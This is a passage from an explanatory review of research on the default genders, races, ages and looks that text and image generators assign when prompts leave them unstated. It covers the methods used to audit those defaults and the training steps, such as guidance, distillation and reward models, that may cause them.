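Zheng and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't by itself show unfairness. An invented CEO can't be the wrong sex, so only the distribution over many answers can be judged, and that requires a justified target. They consider the makeup of the profession a poor default because it reflects past barriers to entry and promotion. Someone simulating a real workforce could justify using it, but someone who wants a fictional CEO has given no such reason. They prefer the makeup of the country's residents, 49.8% of whom are women, because they think a prompt naming a place refers to its public, and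 each member of that public has an equal claim to appear. They acknowledge that others may reject these premises. Here the choice affects only the size of the excess, since women are over-represented by either standard.

The choice of target distribution matters more for other attributes. In a larger test covering 12 countries and regions and six roles, the researchers told six models to state each character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but let the models choose them. They compared the answers on the last three with the population, using a score that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The models averaged between 0.51 and 0.61. A model that always chose a group containing a quarter of the residents would score about 0.55. When the researchers switched to a target with equal shares for every category, the score for a given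 combination of place, role and attribute changed by about 0.3 on average.

These figures apply only when the prompt requested the attributes. Without that request, the stories rarely stated enough about race, religion or sexual orientation to compare all six models. The researchers counted only explicit statements, whereas Shieh and colleagues relied on names. Counting explicit statements could therefore find no mention of race in recent models' output, while analyzing names could find a racial imbalance.

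### Animals without a sex

A model can also leave sex unstated in the story itself. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which a talking animal (a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit) says that it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. They collected 23,800 continuations and used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal.

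In 57.2% of the stories the animal had no sex, because the model called it "it" or repeated "the pig". It was male in 40.6% and female in 2.2%, and more than half of the females were cats. Some 1,300 readers of an online magazine, who don't represent the public, had completed nearly the same story in an earlier survey. They made the animal male about as often (39.9%) but female more often (13.4%). GPT-5.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models tested, made 65.2% of its animals male.

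Finkley and colleagues argue that this kind of neutrality contributes to erasing women, since the stories that leave out the animal's sex seem to come mainly at the expense of female characters. Among stories that did give the animal a sex, only about 5% made it female, compared with 25% in the survey. The imbalance therefore remains even if calling a pig "it" harms nobody and leaves the reader free to choose.

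Recent models make most American CEOs women but almost no bears female. Finkley and colleagues chose animals because they expected developers to have worked on stories about people in particular jobs and overlooked stories about animals. Their experiment can't confirm that explanation, but the contrast shows that an audit limited to occupations can miss a strong gender default in other kinds of stories.

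### Younger women and older men

A model can balance the number of men and women and still describe them differently. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o mini write résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. Most prompts included a man's or a woman's name, and the researchers matched the two sets of names for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest.

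The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently, and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. US census data show no clear age difference between working men and women. When the researchers requested résumés with no name or sex, the people described were older than the named women and younger than the named men.

The age difference did not depend on the names the researchers supplied either. In another version, the prompt asked the model to state the applicant's gender without specifying one, and the men it produced were 1.3 years older than the women in the same occupation. A neutral prompt therefore allowed the same stereotype, because the model chose a gender and then an age to match.

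GPT-4o mini then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. Older men scored highest, but young women outscored young men. Part of the age advantage is reasonable, since older applicants had more experience. The bias that matters most came earlier, when the model gave the women less experience in the résumés it wrote. Deleting names before the scoring would leave those shorter careers unchanged.

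The effect matters most in sample résumés, fictional candidates and other text where the model invents the career. A woman who supplies her own dates doesn't need the model to invent them, though she might not notice if it described her experience more modestly. The experiment used one small model from 2024, and a newer one might behave differently.

### Guessing who asked the question

Real cues such as dialect can reveal a great deal about a chatbot's user. To see what models do without such cues, Panda and colleagues told 18 models to guess who had asked each of 212 questions on everyday subjects such as credit scores, scholarships and medical appointments. They had removed any question with a name, a pronoun or a culturally specific reference. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 were among the models that guessed almost every time. Size made little difference. Qwen2.5-72B, a large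 model, rarely guessed race or sex but guessed education more than 95% of the time.

The models nearly always guessed that the asker was white, urban and well educated, and usually that the asker was well off. Most also guessed "male" more often than "female", though Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed "female" slightly more often. In their explanations, models linked technical or financial questions to men and questions about care, teaching or planning to women. They often justified "male" as a neutral assumption, or not at all, but gave specific reasons for "female", following the pattern of markedness.

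The prompt makes these guesses hard to interpret. The models were told to decide on the best of two options for each attribute, "White" and "Black" for race, with no "unknown". A person who had to bet on the race of 212 American strangers this way would do best to say "white" every time, so a uniform answer is weak evidence that a model believes all its users are white. The lean towards men is harder to defend, since men are only about half the population. GPT-5 declined despite the format, so the prompt didn't force the other models to answer.

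Panda and colleagues then added an instruction not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" when the question gave no clear clue. Guesses about sex and race almost disappeared. Some guesses about education remained, and Claude 3.5 Haiku still guessed more than the other models. The models thus seem to have made many of their original guesses because they were asked to. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it leaves open whether unstated guesses affect the models' answers.

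The researchers tested whether GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B silently treat askers as male or female. For each question, they collected an ordinary answer, one written for a man and one written for a woman. If a model silently treats an asker as male, its ordinary answer should be closer to the man's version. They compared the answers using embeddings and report that the ordinary answer was closer to the version for the sex the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 to the man's version and 0.96 to the woman's. In one example, the ordinary answer about mutual funds and the man's version both focused on features such as diversification and professional management, while the woman's version added long-term wealth and major life goals.

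The differences were small, between 0.01 and 0.03, and the effect was negligible in one of the six comparisons. The measure is also unclear, because Panda and colleagues describe it as similarity but label the figures as distances. Two answers to the same question would usually have a similarity of about 0.95, whereas a distance of 0.95 would normally mean that they had little in common. If the figures are similarities, the ordinary answers were slightly closer to the version for the other sex, which would reverse the finding.

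Even if the label is right, the guess may not have shaped the answer. A question about cybersecurity could lead a model to guess "male" and also to answer in a technical style, without the guess affecting the style. Changing the guess while keeping the question fixed would show whether the guess affects the answer. In open-weight models, one could do this by removing the internal direction associated with sex, as Karvonen and Marks did for job applicants, and checking whether the ordinary answers change.

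## Whom does an image generator draw when the prompt names no one?

The 3,200 images that Balestri generated from "a person, photorealistic" and three near-synonyms show how narrow an image generator's defaults can be.

Balestri tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also called Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 at their default settings, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. Software labelled 95.9% of Gemini's faces and 96.9% of GPT Image's as white. In 1,600 images, it labelled none of Gemini's faces as Black or Asian, and labelled 38 of GPT Image's as Black and 6 as Asian.

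On sex, the generators went opposite ways. Women made up 93.7% of Gemini's images, and men made up 70.6% of GPT Image's. Taken together, the images were 61.5% women, a mild imbalance that describes neither generator. The wording also mattered, though most people would use the four phrases interchangeably:

| Phrase | Women in Gemini's images | Women in GPT Image's images |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
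| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

GPT Image draws almost no women when prompted with "a human being" but favours them when prompted with "someone", so the conclusion of an auditor who tried only one phrase would depend on which one they chose. With 400 images per phrase, chance rarely moves the share of women by more than five points, so it can't explain the difference. Balestri suggests that the model associates "someone" with women, but this describes the result more than it explains it.

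Both generators drew mostly young adults. The average apparent age was 26.5 in Gemini's images and 31.7 in GPT Image's, and children and old people rarely appeared.

### The male default has broken up

Later audits build on several from 2023. Bianchi and colleagues tested prompts that gave no demographic details and found that "a person stealing" produced people with dark skin, as cited in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026). *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) reports that Luccioni and colleagues audited 150 occupations in several generators and found that white people and men dominated. Ghosh and Caliskan found that images of "a person" from Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open-weight generators, most resembled light-skinned Western men, according to Balestri.

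Most generators still draw mainly white faces, but the share of women now varies widely between models. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 faces from each of eight open models, four Western and four Chinese, using a prompt for a photorealistic portrait of a person. The share of women ranged from 3% in Proteus to 95% in SANA. The average was about 42%, so the pooled images would look nearly balanced. Three models drew white faces more than 80% of the time. Hunyuan, a Chinese model, drew Asian faces about 90% of the time, but most of the other Chinese models over-represented white people, much as the Western ones did.

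The language of the prompt can matter as much as its phrasing. Kolors, another Chinese model, drew 46.2% women when the prompt was in English, but 0.3% when Wei and colleagues used a Chinese prompt with no marker of sex. The other three Chinese models showed no such effect.

Wei and colleagues also counted combinations of attributes. Of the 1,000 faces Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew, 13.9% were Black, not far below their estimate of 16.9% for the world, and 17.2% were women. Nearly all were young. If race, sex and age had been unrelated, about 23 of the faces would have been young Black women, but only six were. An audit of race alone would have found little wrong with this model's share of Black faces.

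### Competent people and people in danger

Adding a word that doesn't mention sex to a prompt can reverse the sex an image generator draws by default. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) asked three generators for a "color portrait photograph of a person", then for "a competent person" and "a warm person". They chose these adjectives because psychologists have found that people stereotype men as more competent and women as warmer. They collected 192 images per phrase in March and April 2025 and recorded the sex of each person pictured by hand.

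They had expected the plain prompt to produce mostly men. It produced 73.4% women. "Warm" hardly changed the figure, at 71.4%, but "competent" cut it to 23.4%. The results for each generator, with 64 images per phrase, were:

| Generator | "person" | "warm person" | "competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48.4% women | 45.3% | 28.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.5% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 42.2% |

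Adding "competent" to "person" halved Midjourney's share of women, to 42.2%. That is close enough to half for chance to explain the difference, so Midjourney looks the fairest of the three on this prompt, but the result is near even only because its default was strongly female.

Weinmann and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have affected the results. People may associate colourful portraits with women, which would raise the share of women for all three phrases, and "warm" could be read as "warmly dressed". Neither explains the drop from "person" to "competent person", because the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

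They also requested 384 portraits of "a man" and 384 of "a woman". These prompts fixed the number of men and women but left the poses to the generator. Men's faces filled more of the frame on average, and women tilted their heads further. When the generator drew smiles, women smiled more broadly. These differences varied in size by platform, and Stable Diffusion gave men's and women's faces the same prominence.

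The type of scene can also change whom a model draws by default. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, on scenes such as a drowning, an apartment fire or a fall on a subway platform. When the prompt gave no demographic details, 85.7% of the people in danger were men, as were 69.0% of the nearest bystanders. The split between the sexes was on average 27 percentage points from even, compared with 15 in matching scenes without an emergency.

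Most people shown in danger had medium skin tones (68.2%), and only 4.8% had dark ones. Both this study and Balestri's tested GPT Image 1.5, whose faces were overwhelmingly pale in Balestri's study. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Tang and colleagues had multimodal language models judge skin tone, while Balestri measured it from the pixels.

Image generators still often skew towards men when depicting occupations. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes a test of Midjourney on 67 occupations. Men appeared in 82.1% of the images when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described the role. The test used only one image per prompt, so it reveals little about any single job, but it suggests that an illustrator might get a more even mix by describing the work.

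### Looks that the prompt never mentioned

A prompt also leaves open traits that few people would think to specify. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. Their prompts varied race or nationality, sex and occupation but never mentioned looks. They asked 550 American adults to rate the attractiveness of a sample of the generated faces, mixed with photographs of real people, on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated images scored 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

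This default could affect real people. In a second experiment, 570 adults judged the same twelve real-looking candidates for a customer service job after seeing profiles illustrated with either eight very attractive generated faces or ordinary photographs. Those who had seen the generated faces recommended 72.5% of the candidates for interview, compared with 77.4% in the other group. Alvero and colleagues had picked the generated faces for their high ratings, so ordinary output would probably have a smaller effect. The faces also differed from the photographs in polish and demographic mix, so beauty alone may not explain the effect.

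### Cars for nobody in particular

Defaults also affect images that contain no people. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on prompts for cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks. For each product, one prompt named only the product, as in "car, one product only, no people", and nine others added a user, such as "car for women" or "car for elderly people". Each model generated 20 images per prompt, for a total of 8,000 images across all models.

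A language model that can read images, GPT-4o, listed the visible features of each product, such as its colour, shape and background. A human checker agreed with 92.3% of a sample of these labels. For each feature, the researchers then measured how far the images for a named group differed from those for the plain prompt. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the two distributions and *M* is their average, it is

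JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where the sums run over the possible values of the feature. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose that half the cars for the plain prompt are silver and half are black, while every car "for men" is black. The divergence for colour is then about 0.31.

Averaged over products and models, the output of the plain prompt was closest to the output of the prompts for middle-aged people (distance 0.222) and white people (0.234). It was furthest from the output for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). Choi and colleagues conclude that the models' supposedly neutral products resemble those they make for middle-aged and white users. The pattern varied by model, and for Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL the nearest group was men.

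These differences are fairly small for batches of 20 images. One possible explanation is that the models' default toaster is already suited to a white, middle-aged buyer. Another is that the words "for white people" change little because they have few associations with toasters. The second explanation fits the idea of markedness, under which the dominant group needs no label. Either way, buyers from other groups get a different product when they say who they are.

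The product drawn for a named group is often a stereotype. In 26.6% of the combinations of product, model and group, all 20 images shared at least one feature, such as a rose gold color for women's laptops. Deleting "for women" from a laptop prompt would therefore remove a stereotype and give the buyer the model's default laptop.

### From pixels to a skin tone

Every method an auditor could use to classify thousands of generated faces has problems. Generated people have only an appearance, with no actual race or sex to check a label against. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, argue that race categories are social and that nobody can reliably read them from a face. They prefer to measure skin tone, which is visible in the image. But skin colour in an image also depends on the lighting, which image generators often make warm and cinematic.

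Balestri's method first tries to correct for the lighting. It evens out the contrast and blends the result with the original image in equal parts. Then, excluding the face, it takes the brightest pixels in the background as its estimate of white and corrects the colours of the whole image to match. If the brightest thing behind the sitter is a yellow wall, this correction will be wrong.

Next, the software maps 468 points on the face, keeps the areas that are mostly skin, such as the cheeks, jaw, nose and forehead, and removes the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. It sorts the remaining pixels into four clusters by colour and combines the largest clusters until they cover at least 36% of the skin, which limits the influence of glare and deep shadow. It then compares the average colour with the swatches on three published scales and picks the nearest. One scale, the Fitzpatrick, runs from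 type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). A dermatologist devised it to describe how skin reacts to the sun, mainly in white populations, and it distinguishes poorly between darker tones.

About nine in ten of GPT Image's faces were type I or II. Gemini's were more varied, and more than half of its faces for the prompt "a person" were type III. These measurements don't match the race labels. The software labelled 38 of GPT Image's faces Black, but only about four measured type IV or darker. It labelled none of Gemini's faces Black and only 65 anything other than white, yet about 245 measured type IV or darker. Perhaps the colour correction lightened some faces and darkened others, or the race classifier relied on features other than colour. Either way, the "96% white" figure describes the classifier's labels, and an auditor who used only skin tone would have found Gemini noticeably more diverse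 than GPT Image.

Make-up also complicates the measurement of skin tone. Balestri reports that women measured darker than men and attributes part of the difference to the blush and contouring that the generators often add to women's cheeks. This is plausible for Gemini, but most of the women came from Gemini and most of the men from GPT Image, so comparing women with men largely compares the two generators. Within GPT Image, the phrase "someone" produced the most women and the lightest average skin on the ten-point Monk scale, though the difference in skin tone was small.

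Race classifiers are also better at distinguishing some groups than others. Wei and colleagues tested FairFace, a widely used classifier, and found it 97% accurate for sex and 90% for race on photographs of real people. It did much worse on Latino and Indian faces, so they merged these with Middle Eastern faces into a category called "Others". In a test with 19 human raters, the raters were 89% to 97% accurate on white, Black and Asian faces, but they also often confused the groups in the merged category. Small counts such as Gemini's 42 "Latino Hispanic" faces are therefore unreliable. These classifiers also have only two options for sex, so an audit that uses them can't identify non-binary people.

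Gupta and Brown ran their classifier in a mode that returns a label even if it can't find a face. This setting can hide errors, so their report that all 8,100 images contained faces is less reassuring. One of them checked 50 images by eye and agreed with the software on 48.

Software that learned from photographs may also misjudge newer synthetic images. Alvero and colleagues used three programs and human raters to score the attractiveness of faces. For Midjourney, the programs' average gap between generated faces and photographs shrank from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8, which would suggest that the bias was fading. But in the human ratings, the gap grew from 0.97 points to 1.62.

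### Biased compared with what?

Whether a skew counts as bias depends on the target. Smith and colleagues found two main targets for who should appear in images: equal shares for every group, or shares that match the real world. For the sex of "a person", the choice hardly matters, because women are about half of any large population. Gemini and GPT Image miss both targets, one by drawing too many women and the other by drawing too few.

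For race, the possible targets differ greatly. An equal split between the six categories in Balestri's software would make about 17% of people white. The figure for the United States is about 59%, and Wei and colleagues estimate 11% for the world, by assigning most countries to a single racial group. A generator whose people are 96% white exceeds these targets by 79, 37 and 85 percentage points. One that drew 59% white people would match the United States but still have more than five times the world's share. Hunyuan's faces are 90% Asian, which is far from the world's mix but much nearer to China's. Zheng and colleagues, who studied invented characters in text, favour matching the population of the place that the prompt names, but the prompt "a person" names no place.

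With occupations, the choice of target can reverse the verdict. Gupta and Brown collected 8,000 images of 20 occupations from four versions of Stable Diffusion and compared them with official American labour statistics. Men appeared in 76.4% of the images. Three of their occupations show what the comparison does:

| Occupation | Women in images | Women in US workforce | Compared with an equal split | Compared with the workforce |
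|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 1–18% | 48% | too few | too few |
| Librarian, version with the most women | 67% | 84% | too many | too few |
| Pilot, three older versions | 12–20% | 9% | too few | slightly too many |

For scientists, the conclusion is the same under either target. The librarians are 17 points above one target and 17 points below the other. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest version, was the most balanced of the four overall, but only 2% of the pilots it drew were women, which is below both targets.

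Even with the workforce as the target, researchers must choose which workers to count. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor or building cleaner, 29% of whom are women in the United States, or a maid or housekeeper, 89% of whom are. Gupta and Brown used a combined figure of 46%. The models drew women in 8% to 20% of their images of cleaners, which is 9 to 81 points too low, depending on the model and the definition. "Scientist" has the same problem. About 20% of American physicists and 75% of psychologists are women, so a model that draws women in 18% of its images of scientists is nearly accurate for physicists.

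*BAFIS* (2026) compared generated workers with German labour statistics and found no more bias than in the real workforce, whereas earlier work had found that models exaggerated the bias in American figures. The choice of country may explain part of this difference, but the German comparison is loose because the 151 occupations in the test don't correspond directly to the German job market.

Some images should be compared with statistics other than population or employment. Tang and colleagues treat an equal split as the neutral standard for emergencies, but men drown about twice as often as women worldwide. Compared with the real victims, the excess of men in a drowning scene would be smaller. There is much more reason to match the victims in an illustration for a report on drowning than in a poster that teaches swimmers to call for help.

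An audit also needs a rule for how far from the target is too far, and Smith and colleagues found that many audits have none. They cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of American workforce figures. A standard that strict requires a lot of images. For a true share *p* and *n* images, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

When the split is nearly even, 100 images give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 takes about 385 images. Gupta and Brown had 100 images for each occupation and model, enough to detect the missing scientists. For pilots, a version that drew 20% women clearly exceeded the workforce's 9%, but the excess in a version that drew 12% could be due to chance.

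Nizam and Davis propose that whoever requests the images should declare a target share for each group in advance. They score the result by summing the squared differences between each group's actual and target shares. They don't say which target is right, since people can reasonably disagree, but declaring one lets others check the result and object to the choice. For the librarians, the score is 2 × 0.17², or about 0.058, against either target, so it doesn't show whether the generator drew too many women or too few.

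## Where do the defaults come from?

Balestri found that two commercial generators both drew white people about 96% of the time, but tested them only from the outside, which leaves several possible causes. A developer trains an image generator on captioned pictures from the web, and may then train a faster copy and adjust the model to suit people's tastes. When a user submits a prompt, a language model may expand it, and a procedure called guidance makes the image match the text more closely. Any of these steps could change who appears in the picture. Researchers have measured the effects of some of them in open models, but for others the main evidence is an argument about how the step works.

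### Pictures and their captions

Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a family of datasets that pair web images with their captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find and label about 200 million people in one of these datasets. The software labelled 42% of them as men, 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed. It labelled about 28% as white, roughly four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. It could not determine the race of more than half. On a sample of 648 images, its race labels agreed with two human annotators' labels almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

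These imbalances are too small to explain the defaults on their own. Men make up about 55% of the people labelled male or female, yet the share of women drawn by the eight open models Wei and colleagues tested ranged from 3% to 95%.

Which people appear with which words matters more. For more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", Girrbach and colleagues calculated the share of women in the LAION images with that word in the caption. They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion generate 100 images of each word. The dataset's and models' shares had a correlation of 0.80, so a linear fit to the dataset's shares explained about 64% of the variation in the models' shares. This is good evidence that the models learned the sex typical of a word from their data, though society's stereotypes could also have reached them through their text encoder,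 which learned from other web data. The results for race were inconclusive because too few images combined these words with people who weren't white.

Captions can also skew a default by what they leave out. Suppose a dataset has 700 photographs of white people and 300 of Black people, and that captions mention race for 5% of the white people and 80% of the Black people. Of the photographs whose captions just say "a person", 665 show a white person and 60 show a Black person. The dataset is 70% white, but the model learns what "a person" looks like from pictures that are 92% white.

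This pattern is markedness, which Cheng and colleagues found in generated text. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, looked for it in CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned web images. Many image generators use CLIP to interpret prompts. They gave CLIP photographs of faces, balanced across the groups they were comparing, and ranked the label "a photo of a person" against labels that named a race. The plain label ranked first for 47.9% of white faces, but for no more than 5.0% of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian or Latino faces. When the alternatives named a sex, "person" ranked first for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. When they named an age, it ranked first for 59.0% of people in their thirties and 6.7% of those over 70. CLIP was therefore most likely to match the plain label to people who were white, male or in their thirties.

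*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the test for race with three sets of faces. "A photo of a person" matched better than "a photo of a white person" for 51%, 54% and 33% of the white faces, while the label that named a race usually matched better for Black and Asian faces. The pattern therefore holds beyond one set of photographs, though its strength varies.

Neither study counted how often captions mention race. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so it is a plausible conjecture that lopsided captions caused the pattern. Girrbach and colleagues' labels would allow a direct count for LAION. Some evidence links CLIP to the finished pictures. Balestri cites other work by Wolfe and Caliskan in which generators guided by CLIP lightened the skin of Black people when the prompt mentioned a nationality.

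### Guidance

Most image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, a neural network predicts which part of the current image *x* is noise. With guidance, it makes one prediction using the prompt *c* and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

*ε*(guided) = *ε*(*x*) + *w* × [*ε*(*x*, *c*) − *ε*(*x*)].

At *w* = 1, this is just the prediction with the prompt. Developers usually set *w* higher so that the images match the prompt better. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5 for its successor SDXL.

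In an idealised reading, the probability of generating image *x* is then proportional to

*p*(*x*) × *p*(*c* | *x*)^*w*,

where *p*(*x*) is how common such images are in the model and *p*(*c* | *x*) is how well the prompt fits the image. Suppose two groups are equally common in the model, but the prompt fits one of them 1.5 times better. At *w* = 1, that group makes up 60% of the images and the other 40%. At *w* = 5, the advantage is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the split is 88% to 12%. At *w* = 7.5, it is about 95% to 5%.

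Guidance can even reverse a majority, because the power applies only to how well the prompt fits each group. If 80% of the people in a model are men but the prompt fits women 1.5 times better, women make up 27% of the images at *w* = 1 and 84% at *w* = 7.5. This might help explain why some generators draw mostly women even though their training data probably contains more men.

Real samplers don't produce exactly this ideal distribution. The formula exaggerates the prompt's effect separately at each noise level, and raising a noisy distribution to a power gives a different result from raising the clean one to that power and then adding noise. The model's predictions are also imperfect, and a sampler takes a limited number of steps. The 95% in the example illustrates how strong the effect could be, but it is not a forecast for any particular generator.

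Yin and colleagues have evidence that guidance changes the default colours of objects. Increasing SDXL's guidance shifted its colours in a consistent direction, and DMD2, a faster copy of SDXL, differed from it in almost the same direction. The effect of guidance on the sex and race of people is still only an inference from the formula.

### Faster copies

Removing noise in 30 steps is slow, so developers train a second model to produce similar images in about four, a process called distillation. The range of pictures can change even if each one looks as good as the original model's, although users expect the faster model to respond to a prompt in much the same way.

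Yin and colleagues compared 14 faster models with the originals they replace. They used 48 objects, four phrasings and 64 images per phrasing, and a vision-language model labelled the main colour of each object. They then measured how far the two sets of colours differed:

½ Σ |*P*(original) − *P*(faster)|,

where the sum runs over the 11 colours. The result is the share of images that would need to change colour for the two sets to match. The researchers subtracted the difference they would expect from chance. What remained ranged from 5% to 30%, depending on the model. DMD2 drew fewer grey objects and more in warm colours than SDXL, whereas FLUX.1 schnell did the opposite relative to its own original. Standard measures of image quality explained less than 5% of the variation in these shifts, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed them.

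In a smaller test on images of people, Yin and colleagues used 32 prompts that named occupations, with 64 images each, and measured how much each faster model amplified the gender skew of its original. SDXL Turbo amplified it by 0.070 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.113). Two other faster copies of SDXL, LCM and Lightning, hardly changed it (0.001 each), and a faster copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 reduced it slightly (−0.026). Turbo also changed the mix of skin tones most, by 11% of images.

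Distillation does not always increase bias, and its effect depends on how the developer does it. The comparison between SDXL and Turbo also involves a difference in guidance, which SDXL uses and Turbo does not. The figures show what happens when someone replaces SDXL with the faster model, which is what a publisher trying to save money needs to know, but distillation may not account for the whole change.

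### What raters like

Developers also train generators to produce output that people prefer. Raters compare pairs of outputs, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the generator to score highly on it. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best compromise gives each output *x* a probability proportional to

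*p*(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*) / *β*),

where *r*(*x*) is the reward and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Like guidance, this can turn a small preference into a large majority. Suppose a model draws two groups equally often, and raters choose pictures of one group over the other 55% of the time. In the usual scoring system, the difference in reward is the logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. With *β* = 1, the preferred group makes up 55% of the output. With *β* = 0.1, a weaker penalty, it makes up 88%.

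Reward models respond to race and sex. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or sex. Two widely used reward models, HPS and ImageReward, ranked white people highest, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". For occupations, the scores generally favoured whichever sex holds most of those jobs in the United States, but men still scored higher in many jobs that mostly women do.

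To see how this could change pictures, the researchers chose starting noise that produced a person from a particular group, such as an Asian woman, from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the reward, without changing the generator. On average, 76.1% of the people who were not white at the start looked white at the end with ImageReward, and 89.2% with HPS. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the women also became men.

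People who were not white kept their apparent race more often when the researchers lowered the reward than when they raised it, so the direction of the reward mattered. This counts against the objection that the starting noise was unusual, since "a photo of a doctor" rarely produces an Asian woman, and that any adjustment might therefore drift back towards the generator's default. A more serious limitation is that the experiment pushed single images towards a high score. Training a generator on the same score may change it less, and the researchers did not test that.

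The reward models probably learned some of this from people. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video generators, reports gender and ethnicity biases in the human preference data and examines how they pass into reward models. Raters also like attractive people. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that scores from four models trained on human preferences rose with the attractiveness of the face, even though the caption was only "a photo of a face". ImageReward was less affected, perhaps because its raters' instructions put less weight on personal taste. The higher scores for attractive faces may be one reason Alvero and colleagues found generated faces more attractive than photographs.

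Chatbots also go through preference training, and the same formula applies to them. There is only indirect evidence that this training narrows the range of people they invent. Sun and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training and showed that such training can change a model's associations, but they did not ask the model to invent anyone. Preference training might explain why recent models make most fictional American CEOs women, a conjecture that researchers could test by giving an open-weight model the same neutral prompts before and after the training.

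### A longer prompt than the user wrote

An image generator may not receive the user's own words. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, the chat model automatically revises a prompt to improve the result before generating the image. Some developers have deliberately used this step to diversify the people in pictures, but a language model that is only adding detail can also determine who is pictured.

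Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, expand prompts such as "a botanist" into longer descriptions. The expansions often added a sex or an age, with words such as "his", "woman" or "late 40s". The researchers generated ten images per prompt and scored how uneven the mix of people was, from 0 (equal shares for every category) to 1 (the most uneven). The expanded prompts scored 0.02 to 0.09 higher than the short ones in all six models for which the paper gives this comparison with its second judge.

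Part of this increase may come from the study's design. The researchers expanded each prompt once and used the result for all ten images, so a single "his" could make all ten people men. A product that writes a new expansion for each request might write "his" half the time and "her" the other half. Developers can easily check this on OpenAI's service by reading the revised prompts and counting how often they state a sex, race or age.

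Some newer generators use a language model to interpret the prompt, even when they don't write out an expanded version. Park and colleagues found more uneven mixes in four such generators than in four older ones. The two groups also differ in their training data and much else, so this doesn't show that the language model caused the gap. The ranking also depended on which model labelled the images. With GPT-4o, the older-style FLUX.1 Kontext scored higher (0.886) than SANA 1.5 (0.859), which uses a language model.

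A more direct test removed the hidden instructions that tell the language model how to interpret prompts. Qwen-Image's score fell only from 0.902 to 0.890, and SANA's from 0.876 to 0.867. The instructions did put gendered words into the text that the researchers decoded from the language model, and that text matched the people in the images 64% of the time. But nearly all of the skew remained without the instructions, so most of it must come from elsewhere in the system.

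### What deletion hands over

Yin and colleagues also added a colour word to 20 prompts, such as "red" to a request for a car. The difference between the faster models and their originals shrank by 74% to 90%, so the user's choice of model mattered much less. Deleting an attribute from the prompt leaves it dependent on the captions, the guidance setting, the raters and whatever the language model adds.

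The system also fills in every attribute the prompt never mentioned. When Park and colleagues asked for "a female civil engineer", the generators often drew white women with blonde hair. A publisher who deletes "female" from that prompt leaves the engineer's sex to the system too, along with race and hair. The developer can then change the result by releasing a faster model or rewriting its hidden instructions, even if the prompt stays the same.

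## What happens when developers add attributes back to prompts?

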